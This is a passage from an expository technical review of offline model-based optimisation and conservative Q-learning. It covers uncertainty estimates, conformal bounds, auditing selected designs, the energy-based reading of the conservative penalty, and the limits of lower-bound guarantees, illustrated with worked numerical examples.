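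Ghasemipour and colleagues concede that an ensemble sometimes still needs the penalty. If the data contain only expert behaviour, the networks have no examples of bad actions from which to learn that unfamiliar actions are worse. An ensemble also needs the penalty when a small departure from the data can have drastic effects, as when a hopping robot falls over. In these cases they add a penalty like that of conservative Q-learning to each network's loss. Even on the mazes, their best settings with 64 networks kept some of this penalty in seven of nine tasks. This weakens the claim that uncertainty can replace the penalty, although they found that omitting the penalty worked better than making it too strong.

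### How easily other scores would fit

Separate targets and different starting weights do not remove errors that come from the data or the type of network. Fu and Levine use another measure of doubt, which doesn't depend on disagreement between surrogates fitted to the same scores. To judge a new input x, they suppose that its true score is some value y, add the pair (x, y) to the dataset and refit the model. They then record the probability that the refitted model gives to y, and repeat this for every possible value of y. Dividing each probability by their total gives the *normalised maximum likelihood* distribution:

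p_NML(y | x) = p(y | x, θ_y) / Σ p(y′ | x, θ_y′), summed over all possible scores y′,

where θ_y stands for the model's parameters after refitting with (x, y) included.

Suppose the possible scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3. At an input close to the data, the refitted models might give them probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.08, because one extra point cannot outweigh the neighbouring data. Dividing each probability by their total, 1.10, gives an average score of 1.99. At an input far from the data, the model can fit any score it is given, so all four probabilities might be 0.9. Each score then has a probability of 0.25 after dividing, and the average is 1.5, even if the original surrogate predicted 3 with near certainty.

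This can expose the kind of error the five models shared. If the model could have fitted a score of 0.5 as easily as 3, the calculation will show it, however many ordinary surrogates predict 3. But the average moves towards the middle of the range of scores rather than the bottom. In this example it would still be too high for an input whose true score is 0.5, and if every design in the dataset scored below 1.5, the optimiser would still choose the unfamiliar input.

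The exact calculation requires refitting a model for every possible score at every step of the search. Fu and Levine's algorithm, NEMO, approximates this by dividing the scores into 20 or 40 bins and keeping one network for each. At every step, each network trains briefly on the data plus the current input labelled with its bin's score. NEMO then combines the networks into the distribution above and moves the input in the direction that raises the distribution's average. The designer doesn't need to forecast the search path, because the networks train at whatever input the search has reached.

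Fu and Levine also prove a limit on the error. The average under p_NML differs from the prediction of a model refitted with the true score by at most

2g_max √(Γ/2),

where g_max is the highest possible score and Γ is the logarithm of the total in the formula for p_NML. In the example, this is 1.3 at the input near the data and 4.8 at the one far away. The second figure is wider than the whole range of scores, so the bound says nothing there. It becomes uninformative in this way once the probabilities total more than about 1.65. The bound also applies to the exact distribution, whereas NEMO uses an approximation. The value of Γ is more useful as a warning that the data do not settle the prediction.

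### Calibrated bounds with a distance limit

An ensemble's standard deviation has no fixed relation to its actual error, but measurements left out of training can be used to establish one. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) trained five networks on 73,000 runs of an aerodynamic simulator. Their design search used 14 of the networks' outputs, including lift, drag and the load at the wing root.

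They then took 15,000 further runs and calculated, for each of the 14 outputs,

|true value − m| / (σ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that stops the ratio from exploding when the networks agree almost perfectly. They kept the largest of the 14 ratios for each run, and 95% of these were below about 3.34. Their bounds are therefore m ± 3.34(σ + ε). This procedure is a form of *split conformal prediction*. If a new wing comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the bounds will contain all 14 true values at least 95% of the time on average, whatever shape the networks' errors take.

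Before calibration, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained all 14 true values in only 17.5% of test runs. Afterwards they did so in 94.7%, but they were nearly three times as wide. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its error (0.07 to 0.30), so much of the improvement came from widening the intervals generally rather than from identifying bad predictions.

The guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the calibration runs, but an optimiser looks for inputs that differ from them. On 12,000 runs that Lipaei and colleagues selected for extreme shapes and flying conditions, coverage fell to 73.8%. Calibrating separately at different distances from the data raised coverage to 91.1% but made the intervals 55% wider. They note that the formal guarantee does not extend to designs selected by a search.

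They therefore added a distance limit to the search itself. They measured the average distance from each candidate to its 20 nearest training runs, using 12 standardised features such as wing area and speed, and rejected any candidate whose average was above 1.38, a limit that 95% of the calibration runs met. This check does not use the networks' predictions, so it can detect that an input is far from the data even when the networks agree. It would reject the five models' input if that input lay beyond the limit. However, it would miss a shared error close to the data, and it also rejects distant inputs that the surrogate predicts well, which loses one of the main advantages of measuring uncertainty.

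Lipaei and colleagues screened 16,384 wing shapes, kept the 2,998 that met every requirement even at the worst end of the bounds, and chose 20 of the best. They simulated each one at three speeds. The bounds contained all 14 true values in 58 of the 60 runs, which is encouraging after selection. The test was fairly easy, though. The shapes came from an evenly spread list within the range of the training data, so no optimiser could exploit the surrogate's errors. The final check also used the same simulator that had produced the training data, so it could not reveal errors in the simulator.

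### Auditing the winners

A few true measurements can reveal an error that the models share and that their agreement hides. Ma and Zhao show that where the designer takes these measurements matters a great deal.

Suppose a surrogate badly over-scores one candidate in 1,000, and the designer plans to screen 1,000 candidates and build the one that scores highest. If she tests the surrogate on 100 random candidates, she has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one over-scored candidate. If such candidates always rank first, the search will fail 63% of the time.

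Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the search instead. The designer draws a fresh pool, uses the surrogate to pick a winner, measures only that winner, and repeats. In this example, ten rounds would find about six failures. If she ran 59 rounds and saw none, she could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%. Ma and Zhao prove that the number of random checks needed to guarantee a failure rate of at most ρ grows with N/ρ, where N is the pool size. The number of winners she would need to check grows only with 1/ρ, for a given confidence level.

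They tested a related audit on 432 fitted surrogates. Each round compared the winner of one pool with a fresh candidate, which takes two true measurements. After 120 rounds, the audit's ranking of the surrogates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with their performance in real searches. For R², the correlation fell as low as 0.33 in some conditions. The theorems concern pools of candidates, but the principle should carry over to gradient ascent. The designer could run the whole search from several starting points and measure the designs it returns.

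With these measurements, the work is no longer strictly offline. Dozens of them may be feasible for a simulator but not for a new drug. A pass also applies to only one trained surrogate and one way of drawing candidates, so the designer needs a new one if she retrains on the failures just found. She cannot use the surrogate's own predictions to get it. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a procedure that counts predictions as measurements always certifies the worse of two candidates, without making any true measurements.

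Whether an audit reduces the number of true measurements a designer needs depends on the task. Ma and Zhao prove that if she must find the best item on a fixed list, and the items share no structure, a surrogate's predictions cannot reduce the number she needs to be sure she has found it. If she can generate candidates freely and only needs designs above some standard, the savings can be large. In their experiments, certifying 100 such designs took one-fourteenth as many true measurements as working without a surrogate, even counting those used for the training data and the audit. The audit doesn't depend on how the surrogate produces its scores, so a designer can also use it on a surrogate trained with the conservative penalty.

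## The case for separating plausibility from score

A surrogate trained with the conservative penalty must use the same output to predict scores accurately on the data and to give low values away from it, regardless of the true scores there. In *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, Beckham and Pal (2023) show that the penalty trains the surrogate to model which inputs are likely to occur, and they argue that a second network should do this instead.

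### The penalty as a model of likely inputs

Their derivation starts from the *energy-based model*, which turns the output of a network into a probability distribution. The network gives each input x an energy E(x), and the probability of x is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Low energy means high probability. Nobody can compute Z for a realistic design space, but training needs only the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the network's parameters θ, and that gradient avoids Z:

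∇_θ log p(x) = −∇_θE(x) + E[∇_θE(x′)], averaging over x′ from p.

The first term lowers the energy of the data, and the second raises the energy of inputs that the model itself generates.

Generating x′ properly takes a long chain of small random moves. The usual shortcut, *contrastive divergence*, starts each chain at a real data point and stops after a few steps. Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, explain why such short chains can be enough. As long as the chains move the data closer to the model's distribution, even without reaching it, the loss is zero only when the model matches the data.

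Now let the negative energy be the predicted score, −E(x) = f̂(x). The gradient becomes

∇_θf̂(x) − E[∇_θf̂(x′)],

so each update raises the scores of the data and lowers the scores at the ends of short chains that began there. This is the update that the conservative penalty produces when the samples come from gradient ascent. The other part of the loss, the squared error, is the negative of log p(y|x) up to a constant, if the measured score y varies normally around the prediction with a variance of 1. Training therefore fits, approximately,

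log p(y|x) + α log p(x).

The correspondence holds for the gradients when the samples are held fixed, but not for the value of the loss, because the penalty differs from the average of −log p(x) by the entropy of the model's distribution.

By the definition of p(x), the probability of an input is proportional to the exponential of its predicted score, although Beckham and Pal write in places that it is proportional to the score itself. The exponential keeps the probability positive even when the score is negative. It also makes the relative probabilities of inputs depend on the score's units. If scores are in standard deviations, an input that scores one unit higher than another is 2.7 times as likely under the model, and an input that scores three units higher is 20 times as likely.

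### Where the two aims conflict

High-scoring inputs are usually rare in the data, so a surrogate that models frequency has to rank them low. Suppose physicians gave treatment A to 90% of patients and treatment B to 10%, and A scores 0 and B scores 1 in the data. To predict scores, the surrogate should put B one point above A, but to model frequency it should put B about 2.2 points below, because A is nine times as common and the natural log of 9 is about 2.2.

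The tabular formula for conservative Q-learning gives the compromise between them, if μ picks each treatment with probability proportional to exp(Q). B's lead shrinks as α rises, and the treatments tie at α = 0.225. At α = 1, A leads by 0.96. The table has a separate entry for each treatment, so a larger network would not remove this conflict.

The conflict arises only for inputs in the data. Elsewhere there is no squared error, and any α above zero pushes the score down until the model gives the input almost no probability. In principle, a very flexible surrogate with a very small α could score the data accurately and give very low scores everywhere else. Conservative training is meant to produce roughly this surrogate, but whether a real network can learn it is a practical question.

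### Finding peaks and drawing samples

Plain gradient ascent does not draw samples from p(x). It climbs, and given enough steps it stops at a peak, so every search that starts on the slopes of one peak ends in the same place. *Langevin sampling* adds random noise z, from a standard normal distribution, to each step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε²/2)∇f̂(xₜ) + εz.

If f̂(x) = −x²/2, gradient ascent goes to x = 0 from any starting point. Langevin sampling with small steps keeps moving around zero, and its samples have density proportional to exp(−x²/2), a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

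Beckham and Pal call the version with noise a stochastic conservative objective model. They mainly object to plain ascent because its designs may be too alike, so one error in the surrogate could spoil the whole batch. Plain ascent also lacks the assurance that Du and colleagues describe, because concentrating the samples on a few peaks can move them further from the model's distribution.

A designer usually wants the best design, but faithful sampling can be a poor way to find it. Suppose mediocre designs outnumber excellent ones by 1,000 to 1, and the excellent ones score three standard deviations higher. Each excellent design is 20 times as likely to be sampled as each mediocre one, yet only about 2% of the samples will be excellent.

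### The spiral experiment

Beckham and Pal tested the argument on two-dimensional points that lie on a spiral. A design is valid only if it is on the spiral. The score is highest at the origin, which is not on the spiral, so the best valid designs are on the innermost part of the curve. (The printed formula would make the score lowest at the origin, so the formula appears to be missing a minus sign.) The surrogate had one hidden layer of 256 units.

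With α = 0, the surrogate was an ordinary regression model, and its gradient led to the invalid centre. With α = 50, the gradient led to the spiral, but the search only weakly favoured its better part. Plain gradient ascent found only a few distinct points. Langevin sampling found more varied points, but Beckham and Pal could not find an α, small or large, for which the samples were both on the spiral and near the centre.

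They then trained two networks separately, a density model p(x) and an ordinary surrogate f̂(x), and sampled from a distribution proportional to

p(x) · exp(w f̂(x)).

Each Langevin step follows the gradient of log p(x) + w f̂(x), where the weight w sets how much the score counts. With a modest w, most samples landed on the part of the spiral closest to the centre. The designer can change w without retraining either network. Beckham and Pal found that a conservative objective model with a large α trained more stably as the density model than an ordinary energy-based model did.

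The paper attributes the single network's failure to having to learn two tasks, but the decoupled version also has a weight w on the score that the stochastic version lacks. If the score formula is missing a minus sign, scores lie between 0 and 2. Even with a perfect surrogate, the best points on the spiral would then be at most 7.4 times as likely as the worst. The outer turns are also longer than the inner ones, so many samples would land far from the centre. Sampling from the single network in proportion to exp(w f̂(x)) would have tested whether the missing weight explains the failure, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

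The final search also differed greatly from the one used in training. Training ran chains of 100 steps from data points, while the final sampling ran for 50,000 steps from points spread evenly over a square, so it began in places the training chains may never have visited. Trabucco and colleagues, by contrast, keep the final search close to the training one.

Research on images suggests that such a change can matter. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues found that short chains could generate realistic images when every chain used the same starting distribution and number of steps. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that models that produce realistic images after short runs often produce poor ones after long runs. The spiral results for plain gradient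 ascent are therefore weak evidence against the method as Trabucco and colleagues use it. The mismatch doesn't fully explain those results, though, because the decoupled version did well under the same long sampling.

The experiment's other limits are that its results are pictures from two training runs per setting, without measured scores, and that it fixes α instead of setting a threshold τ. It shows that one network can fail at both tasks, but not how often this happens in real design problems.

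### Which methods the argument covers

The energy-based reading fits conservative Q-learning best. The method's penalty is log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) minus the mean Q of the recorded actions. Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* that this equals, up to a constant, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the distribution of actions in the data and a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). When there are only a few possible actions, the sum can be computed exactly, without sampling.

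This reading fits conservative objective models more loosely. In the earlier example, the surrogate with a well-placed bend rises to the data point at x = 1 and stays flat beyond it. As a density, it would make every x above 1 equally likely, out to infinity, so the probabilities could not add up to one. It still works for optimisation because the search stops at x = 1.

In COMBO, the samples depend on a learned dynamics model as well as on the Q-function, so their distribution is not simply proportional to exp(Q). In pessimistic reward fine-tuning, the base language model determines which responses can be sampled. It already acts as a separate model of plausible responses, so the case for adding another is weaker.

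### Separation in control

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried a form of separation. They first fit a model π_β of how the data choose actions, then define the Q-function as

Q(s, a) = O(s, a) + log π_β(a|s),

where a network learns the offset O. Training fits the sum to the usual targets and adds a charge on the squared slope of O with respect to the action. Their toy problem shows why the two parts have to fit together.

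Actions run from −1 to 1, but the data contain only actions spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The reward is |a| − 0.125 within that narrower range and minus infinity outside it, so the best recorded actions are at ±0.25. Kostrikov and colleagues model the recorded actions with a Laplace distribution, whose log density falls linearly on either side of zero, with a slope of about 8 for these data.

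The simplest way to separate plausibility from score is to fit the reward alone and then add α log π_β(a), much as the decoupled version does on the spiral. If the fitted reward continues in a straight line outside the data, the total is (1 − 8α)|a| plus a constant. For α below 0.125, the total rises all the way to the ends of the range, at ±1. For α above 0.125, it is highest at zero, the worst recorded action, so no α puts the peak at ±0.25. The curves that Kostrikov and colleagues plot for several weights also peak either far outside the data or far from the best actions.

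The paper's own method fits O and log π_β together, with Q as their sum. Within the data, log π_β falls at a rate of 8, so O has to rise at a rate of 9 to give Q its true slope of 1. Outside the data, the penalty flattens O, so Q falls at a rate of 8. In this idealised case, Q peaks at exactly ±0.25.

The simple version fails here partly because the Laplace distribution is a crude model of evenly spread actions. An accurate density would drop to zero at ±0.25, and then almost any weight would work. But real density models have errors, and separation alone was not enough in the full benchmark tasks. Without the penalty on the slope of O, results collapsed on most tasks. With ten times the usual penalty, the policy stayed too close to the data. This helped when the data came from experts but hurt when they came from a mediocre policy.

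The method still acts on the optimiser's own samples, since it penalises the slope of O at actions from the current policy, whereas conservative Q-learning penalises the scores of such actions. Training took 7.6 hours, including the time to train the model of recorded actions, compared with 16.3 hours for conservative Q-learning.

### Limiting the search

A designer can also leave the surrogate unpenalised and use the second model to decide where the search may go. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, do this with a generative model. They train it on an initial set of designs, then repeat three steps:

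1. Draw a batch of designs from the current generative model.
2. Weight each design by the surrogate's probability that it beats a threshold, and by how likely it is under the original generative model compared with the current one.
3. Retrain the generative model on the weighted designs, and adjust the threshold.

The second weight keeps the search from drifting towards designs that the original model considers implausible, even if the surrogate scores them highly.

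*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) uses a *source critic* c, a small network that learns to tell recorded designs from the search's proposals. Training maximises the mean of c on the data minus its mean on the proposals. This difference is the conservative penalty with its sign reversed, applied to a separate network. Tight limits on the critic's weights stop its output from changing too steeply.

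The search then maximises f̂(x) subject to

E[c] over the data − c(x) ≤ 0,

so a design must look at least as typical as the average recorded one. That is a strict limit, since some of the recorded designs will fail it themselves. In practice, the search maximises

f̂(x) − λ(E[c] over the data − c(x)),

which allows some trade between score and typicality. Yao and colleagues retrain the critic every few rounds as the search moves. They can do this offline because the critic needs no true scores.

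The multiplier λ raises the same difficulty as α. Yao and colleagues choose it automatically during the search, by trying 200 settings and keeping the one with the highest value of a standard bound on the constrained problem. They compared this with five fixed settings, from ignoring the critic to ignoring the surrogate, and no fixed setting was best on all eight tasks. When each method could submit only one design, the automatic choice had an average rank of 1.9 among the six versions, compared with 2.4 for the best fixed setting. In designing a fluorescent protein, ignoring the surrogate gave the best single design.

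One of their tasks was to find a molecule that repels water and has few rings. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the data had two or more rings, and the surrogate's typical error on them was 25.5, compared with 4.6 for the whole dataset. The search without the critic produced a molecule with two rings. The search with the critic produced a long chain without rings, whose true score was 22.1, twice the best in the data.

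That molecule is a favourable example. Single designs from ten runs with the critic scored 21.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 33.2. When each run could test 128 designs and keep the best, the search averaged 135 without the critic and 122 with it. The critic seems most useful when the designer can build only one or a few designs.

### When plausibility is harder to learn

Trabucco and colleagues reply that valid designs can be harder to model than scores. This objection is strongest against a method like that of Brookes and colleagues, which needs a generative model of the designs before it can search. A source critic only has to separate the data from the proposals the search makes. But the method of Yao and colleagues still needs a known distribution to draw random inputs from when it sets λ. For discrete designs, they get one by training an autoencoder, which maps each design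 to a list of continuous numbers and back.

Du and colleagues report that training energy-based density models with contrastive divergence is often unstable and that Langevin chains get stuck, so that on images they may all converge to the same picture. They trace some of the instability to the usual update, which leaves out how a change in the network moves the samples. Trabucco and colleagues leave out the same effect when they hold the penalised samples fixed. Moving plausibility to a second network does not remove these difficulties if that network is trained in the same way.

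Beckham and Pal suggest a diffusion model for the second network. It learns the gradient of log p(x) directly by removing noise from corrupted data, so training doesn't require generating samples. The search can then add the surrogate's gradient to the diffusion model's. They expect this to be more robust than contrastive divergence but do not test this.

More recently, *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones, rather than modelling all valid designs. Because the data contain few high-scoring designs, the method fits several Gaussian processes to them and treats each one's mean prediction as a practice problem. These are smooth surrogates whose settings control how quickly the score can vary. The method collects low- and high-scoring inputs from each practice problem, and the network learns to move from the low-scoring group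 to the high-scoring one in small, noisy steps. The trained network then moves the best recorded designs in the same way.

This gives the network far more examples, but no new measurements. Every high-scoring example comes from a Gaussian process fitted to the same dataset, so the path that the network learns can include errors that these processes share. Far from the data, their mean predictions return to the dataset's average score, which limits the damage somewhat because the high-scoring examples tend to lie near recorded designs.

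## Whether the guarantee covers the points the optimiser reaches

Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough conservative penalty stops a Q-function from over-scoring the penalised actions on average, and Trabucco and colleagues adapt the proof to design problems. But a designer builds only the one design her search returns, so she needs to know whether the guarantee holds for that design, and whether a design with a trustworthy score is also a good one.

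### An average over the penalised samples

Suppose there are finitely many inputs and the surrogate can give each one any score it likes. Let D(x) be the share of the data at input x, μ(x) the share of the penalised samples there, and y(x) the measured score. The loss is

α Σ (μ(x) − D(x)) f̂(x) + ½ Σ D(x) (f̂(x) − y(x))².

Its derivative with respect to f̂(x) is α(μ(x) − D(x)) + D(x)(f̂(x) − y(x)), which is zero when

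f̂(x) = y(x) − α(μ(x)/D(x) − 1).

This is the earlier formula for a table of Q-values, with inputs in place of actions. With α = 0.5 and three inputs, it gives these shifts:

| Input | Share of data, D | Share of penalised samples, μ | μ/D | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 | −3.0 |

Averaged over the data, the shifts come to zero. Averaged over the penalised samples, they come to −2.01. This second average always equals −α times

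Σ (μ(x) − D(x))² / D(x),

the *chi-square divergence* between the two distributions, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. So if the measured scores are accurate and μ differs from D, any α above zero makes the surrogate under-score the penalised samples on average.

The penalised surrogate also over-scores A and B, the common inputs. If all three inputs have a true score of 1, it gives A, B and C scores of 1.4, 1.25 and −2. An optimiser that takes the highest score picks A, which is over-scored by 0.4, although an unpenalised surrogate would have scored all three correctly. The guarantee still holds, but it mostly concerns C, which the optimiser now avoids.

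Updating the penalised samples during training reduces this problem. If μ is proportional to exp(f̂), as in conservative Q-learning, μ and the scores change together until μ settles at about 0.41, 0.38 and 0.21. A is then over-scored by only 0.09, but it still has the highest score.

If a penalised input is missing from the data, the loss has no minimum, because nothing in it stops that input's score from falling indefinitely. Sharing parameters across inputs usually prevents this in a neural network, because lowering one score without limit would ruin the fit elsewhere. The threshold τ also prevents it, because training stops lowering scores once the penalised samples' average advantage over the data is within τ.

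However, limiting the advantage does not make the surrogate a lower bound on the true score. If scores on the data average 1 and every penalised sample is the same unseen input, then with τ = 0.5 the surrogate may score that input at 1.5 even if its true score is 0. In the earlier one-parameter example, τ = 0.5 gives an α of 0.41 and leaves the selected design over-scored by 0.91. Removing the over-scoring took an α of 1.41. The proofs assume that α is large enough for the bound to hold, but the automatic rule raises α only until the advantage is within τ.

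### The theorems for Q-functions

For the version of conservative Q-learning without the raising term, Kumar and colleagues prove a *pointwise* bound, which holds for every action in every recorded state. In outline, with high probability,

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a) − accumulated penalty + accumulated sampling error.

The penalty at each step is αμ(a|s)/π_β(a|s), where π_β is again the rule that chose the actions in the data. The sampling error comes from having only a few noisy examples of each reward and next state, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Both the penalty and the error add up over future steps, with later steps discounted. If α is large enough, the penalty outweighs the error.

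The theorem requires every action that μ picks to appear in the data. The derived value of α also depends on the smallest ratio μ/π_β, so it is finite only if μ gives every action a nonzero probability.

Adding the raising term gives up the pointwise bound in exchange for less under-scoring. The bound now applies to a policy's average predicted value in each recorded state, and it requires μ to be that same policy. The necessary α is more than

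C / ((1 − γ)√n) ÷ Σₐ π(a|s) (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

in the least favourable state. Here n is the number of times the state appears in the data, and C grows with the size and variability of the rewards. The divisor is the chi-square divergence between the policy and the data.

The penalty protects against unfamiliar actions but not against noise in familiar ones, because it vanishes as the policy approaches the data while the sampling error remains. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and 100 records of a state, a policy whose divergence from the data is 4.02 needs an α of about 2.5, or about 0.25 with 10,000 records. A policy with a divergence of 0.04 needs an α of 250 with 100 records. If the policy matches the data exactly, no α is large enough.

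The working algorithm departs from this theorem because it penalises actions in proportion to exp(Q) instead of penalising the policy itself. A further theorem, which Kumar and colleagues state without sampling error, allows for the difference if the policy stays close to the penalised distribution. Let ε be the *total variation* between them, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of actions. The bound holds if

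chi-square divergence of μ from the data ≥ ε × the largest μ/π_β.

In the three-input example, once μ has settled, the divergence is 0.14 and the largest ratio is 2.1, so ε can be at most 0.07. A policy that always picks A is 0.59 away from μ, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. This is consistent with the over-scoring of 0.09.

The average bound also depends on which samples have their scores raised. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can hold for every policy only if those samples follow the same distribution as the data. Suppose training instead raises scores on a distribution that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and penalises a policy that picks them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With α = 0.5, the penalised policy's average score rises by 0.5. This is a concern for any variant that raises scores on a reference set other than the data, as pessimistic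 reward fine-tuning does.

All these results assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A robot's recorded states rarely repeat exactly, so most of the counts would be one or zero. Kumar and colleagues extend the average bound to Q-functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, and to neural networks under the *neural tangent kernel* approximation. This approximation treats a network as linear in its parameters during each small training step, and it becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. The extended bounds average over the recorded states as well as over actions, so they could hold even if the Q-function badly over-scores a policy in some states. The paper leaves a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

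### The proposition for design

Trabucco and colleagues prove their result under the same approximation. It says that the surrogate's average score at the end points of the training ascent is at most the average true score there. It assumes that:

- α is large enough
- the true score and the surrogate both have limited slopes (they are *Lipschitz*), and the surrogate's limit is much the larger of the two
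- the network trains as the neural tangent kernel approximation describes
- the training ascent includes random noise that can carry it to any input
- the final search takes no more steps than the training ascent.

The implementation meets the last condition, with 50 steps in both cases. It doesn't add the noise, although that would be easy to do. The assumption of a limited slope may be unrealistic for problems where a tiny change can ruin a design.

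The result also averages over ascents from designs across the dataset, whereas the final search starts from the best design. In the superconductor task, the surrogate trains on 17,010 of the 21,263 designs, so the ascent from the best design is only one of 17,010 in the average. It could end at a badly over-scored design without noticeably changing that average.

Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge this by adding an offset for the final design, which depends on the surrogate's slope limit and the distance from that design to the other end points. If L̂ and L are the slope limits of the surrogate and the true score, the surrogate can over-score the final design by at most

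(L̂ + L) × the average distance to the training end points.

This guarantee can be very weak in high dimensions. Each superconductor is a list of 86 numbers, and the method rescales each to a variance of 1. Two typical designs are then about √(2 × 86), or 13, apart. If the end points are as spread out as the data and the two slope limits add up to 1, the bound allows the final design to be over-scored by 13 standard deviations.

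The proof also relies on an argument from Kumar and colleagues that the penalty's net effect never raises the penalised samples' average score. This argument fails for some surrogates, such as the one-parameter model f̂(x) = wx. Suppose the data contain one design, x = 1, with a score of −1, and the true score is −x everywhere. Without a penalty, training gives w = −1 and every prediction is correct. Gradient ascent moves left, towards higher scores, and after ten steps of size 0.05 it ends at x = 1 + 0.5w, which is 0.5.

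The penalty reduces the end point's advantage over the data point, which is possible here only by flattening the line, and that raises both scores. Training settles at w = −1/(1 + 0.5α), and for any α above zero the surrogate's score at the end point is not a lower bound on the true score. With α = 0.5, w is −0.8 and the search ends at x = 0.6, where the surrogate predicts −0.48 and the true score is −0.6. With α = 4, the surrogate over-scores the end point by 0.56, and this error approaches 1 as α increases further.

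Adding a constant term, so that f̂(x) = wx + b, fixes this example because the surrogate can then flatten the line while still fitting the data point. Real networks have a constant term, so the result may well hold for many of them. But the published argument considers one gradient step at a time, and a single step can raise the score at the end point even with a constant term.

### When the final search differs from the training search

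The formula for free scores shows exactly what a change of optimiser does. If the final search returns input x with probability π(x), its average shift in score is

−α (Σ π(x) μ(x)/D(x) − 1).

The surrogate under-scores the returned inputs on average only if the ratio μ/D averages more than 1 over them. A search that always returns A, where the ratio is 0.2, does not meet this condition. A search that returns C 12% of the time and A otherwise barely meets it, but that average gives little assurance to a designer who builds A.

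A search that runs longer than the training ascent can go past the points where that ascent stopped and reach inputs that are in neither the data nor the penalised samples. The loss has no term for these inputs, so their scores depend on how the network extrapolates. This happened in the longer search in the earlier one-parameter example.

Changing the starting points or the search method can cause the same problem, even without extra steps. Training ascents may miss a false peak that lies beyond a dip in the score, but a search from random starting points could climb it. An evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, could jump across the dip even when it starts from the data. A designer who swaps gradient ascent for a stronger optimiser may therefore get worse designs from the same surrogate.

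Direct tests of these mismatches are limited. Trabucco and colleagues varied the length of the final search, but not its starting points or the kind of optimiser. They also varied τ on one robot-control task and one DNA task, and found that looser thresholds made long searches more stable. This is surprising if stability comes from the strength of the penalty, and it suggests that the lower-bound theory doesn't fully explain why the method works. Beckham and Pal's spiral experiment changed the length of the search and its starting points together, so it is unclear which change caused the damage.

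*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to concentrate on the optimiser's path. It calls a problem *algorithm-dependent learnable* if a model can learn it accurately at the points a particular optimiser will query, and proves that this is enough for several standard combinations of optimiser and problem. For gradient descent on convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere, the model needs accurate gradients along the path. For greedy selection when each added item contributes less as the collection grows, it needs accurate values.

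This supports the choice of where to train the surrogate, but these theorems require accurate predictions along the path, and the conservative penalty only makes predictions lower. A surrogate that scores the first good step too low may stop the search before it makes any progress. The theorems also require accuracy for one specific optimiser, so changing the optimiser removes their guarantee too.

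### Why a lower bound is not enough

Even a perfect lower bound need not lead to a good choice, and a short argument shows what is missing. Suppose f̂ is a lower bound at every input and the optimiser picks x̂, the input with the highest predicted score. For any alternative x′, let u(x′) be the amount by which the surrogate under-scores it. Then

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) ≥ f̂(x′) = f(x′) − u(x′).

The left inequality is the lower bound, and the right one holds because the optimiser chose x̂ over x′. So x̂ can be worse than x′ by at most u(x′). The guarantee is therefore only as good as the surrogate's accuracy at the good alternatives to x̂.

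Suppose treatment A has a true score of 0.6 and a lower bound of 0.5 from thousands of records. Treatment B has a true score of 0.9 but a lower bound of only 0.2, because it has just three records. The optimiser picks A and loses 0.3, which is within the guaranteed maximum loss of 0.7, the gap between B's true score and its lower bound. With more records of B, a good method could raise B's lower bound towards 0.9 and choose B.

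*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) extends this argument to sequences of decisions. Its regret bound depends on how uncertain the estimates are along the path the best policy would take, so the data need good *coverage* of that path, but not of every bad policy. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for general classes of Q-function, in which the learned policy is competitive with the policies that the data cover. Neither result guarantees that the learned policy will match a good policy whose actions are missing from the data.

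The same argument shows how far conservative Q-learning can fall short of a given alternative. If the targets are accurate and training penalises each policy's own actions when evaluating it, then in a one-step problem the surrogate under-scores a policy by α times its chi-square divergence from the data. For a policy that always takes an action with share p in the data, the divergence is 1/p − 1. That is 1 for an action that physicians chose half the time, 9 for one they chose 10% of the time, and 99 for one they chose 1% of the time. With α = 0.5, the learned policy could fall short of always choosing the 10% action by as much as 4.5.

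In the pessimism theorems, the amount subtracted reflects uncertainty, which falls as records accumulate. The conservative penalty depends on an action's share of the data, so for a fixed α, a treatment given to 10% of patients gets the same penalty whether that means 10 patients or 10,000. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for a lower bound shrinks as the data grow. A designer therefore has to lower α to benefit from more data, but their theorems give only a rough idea of how far, because the constants are unknown.

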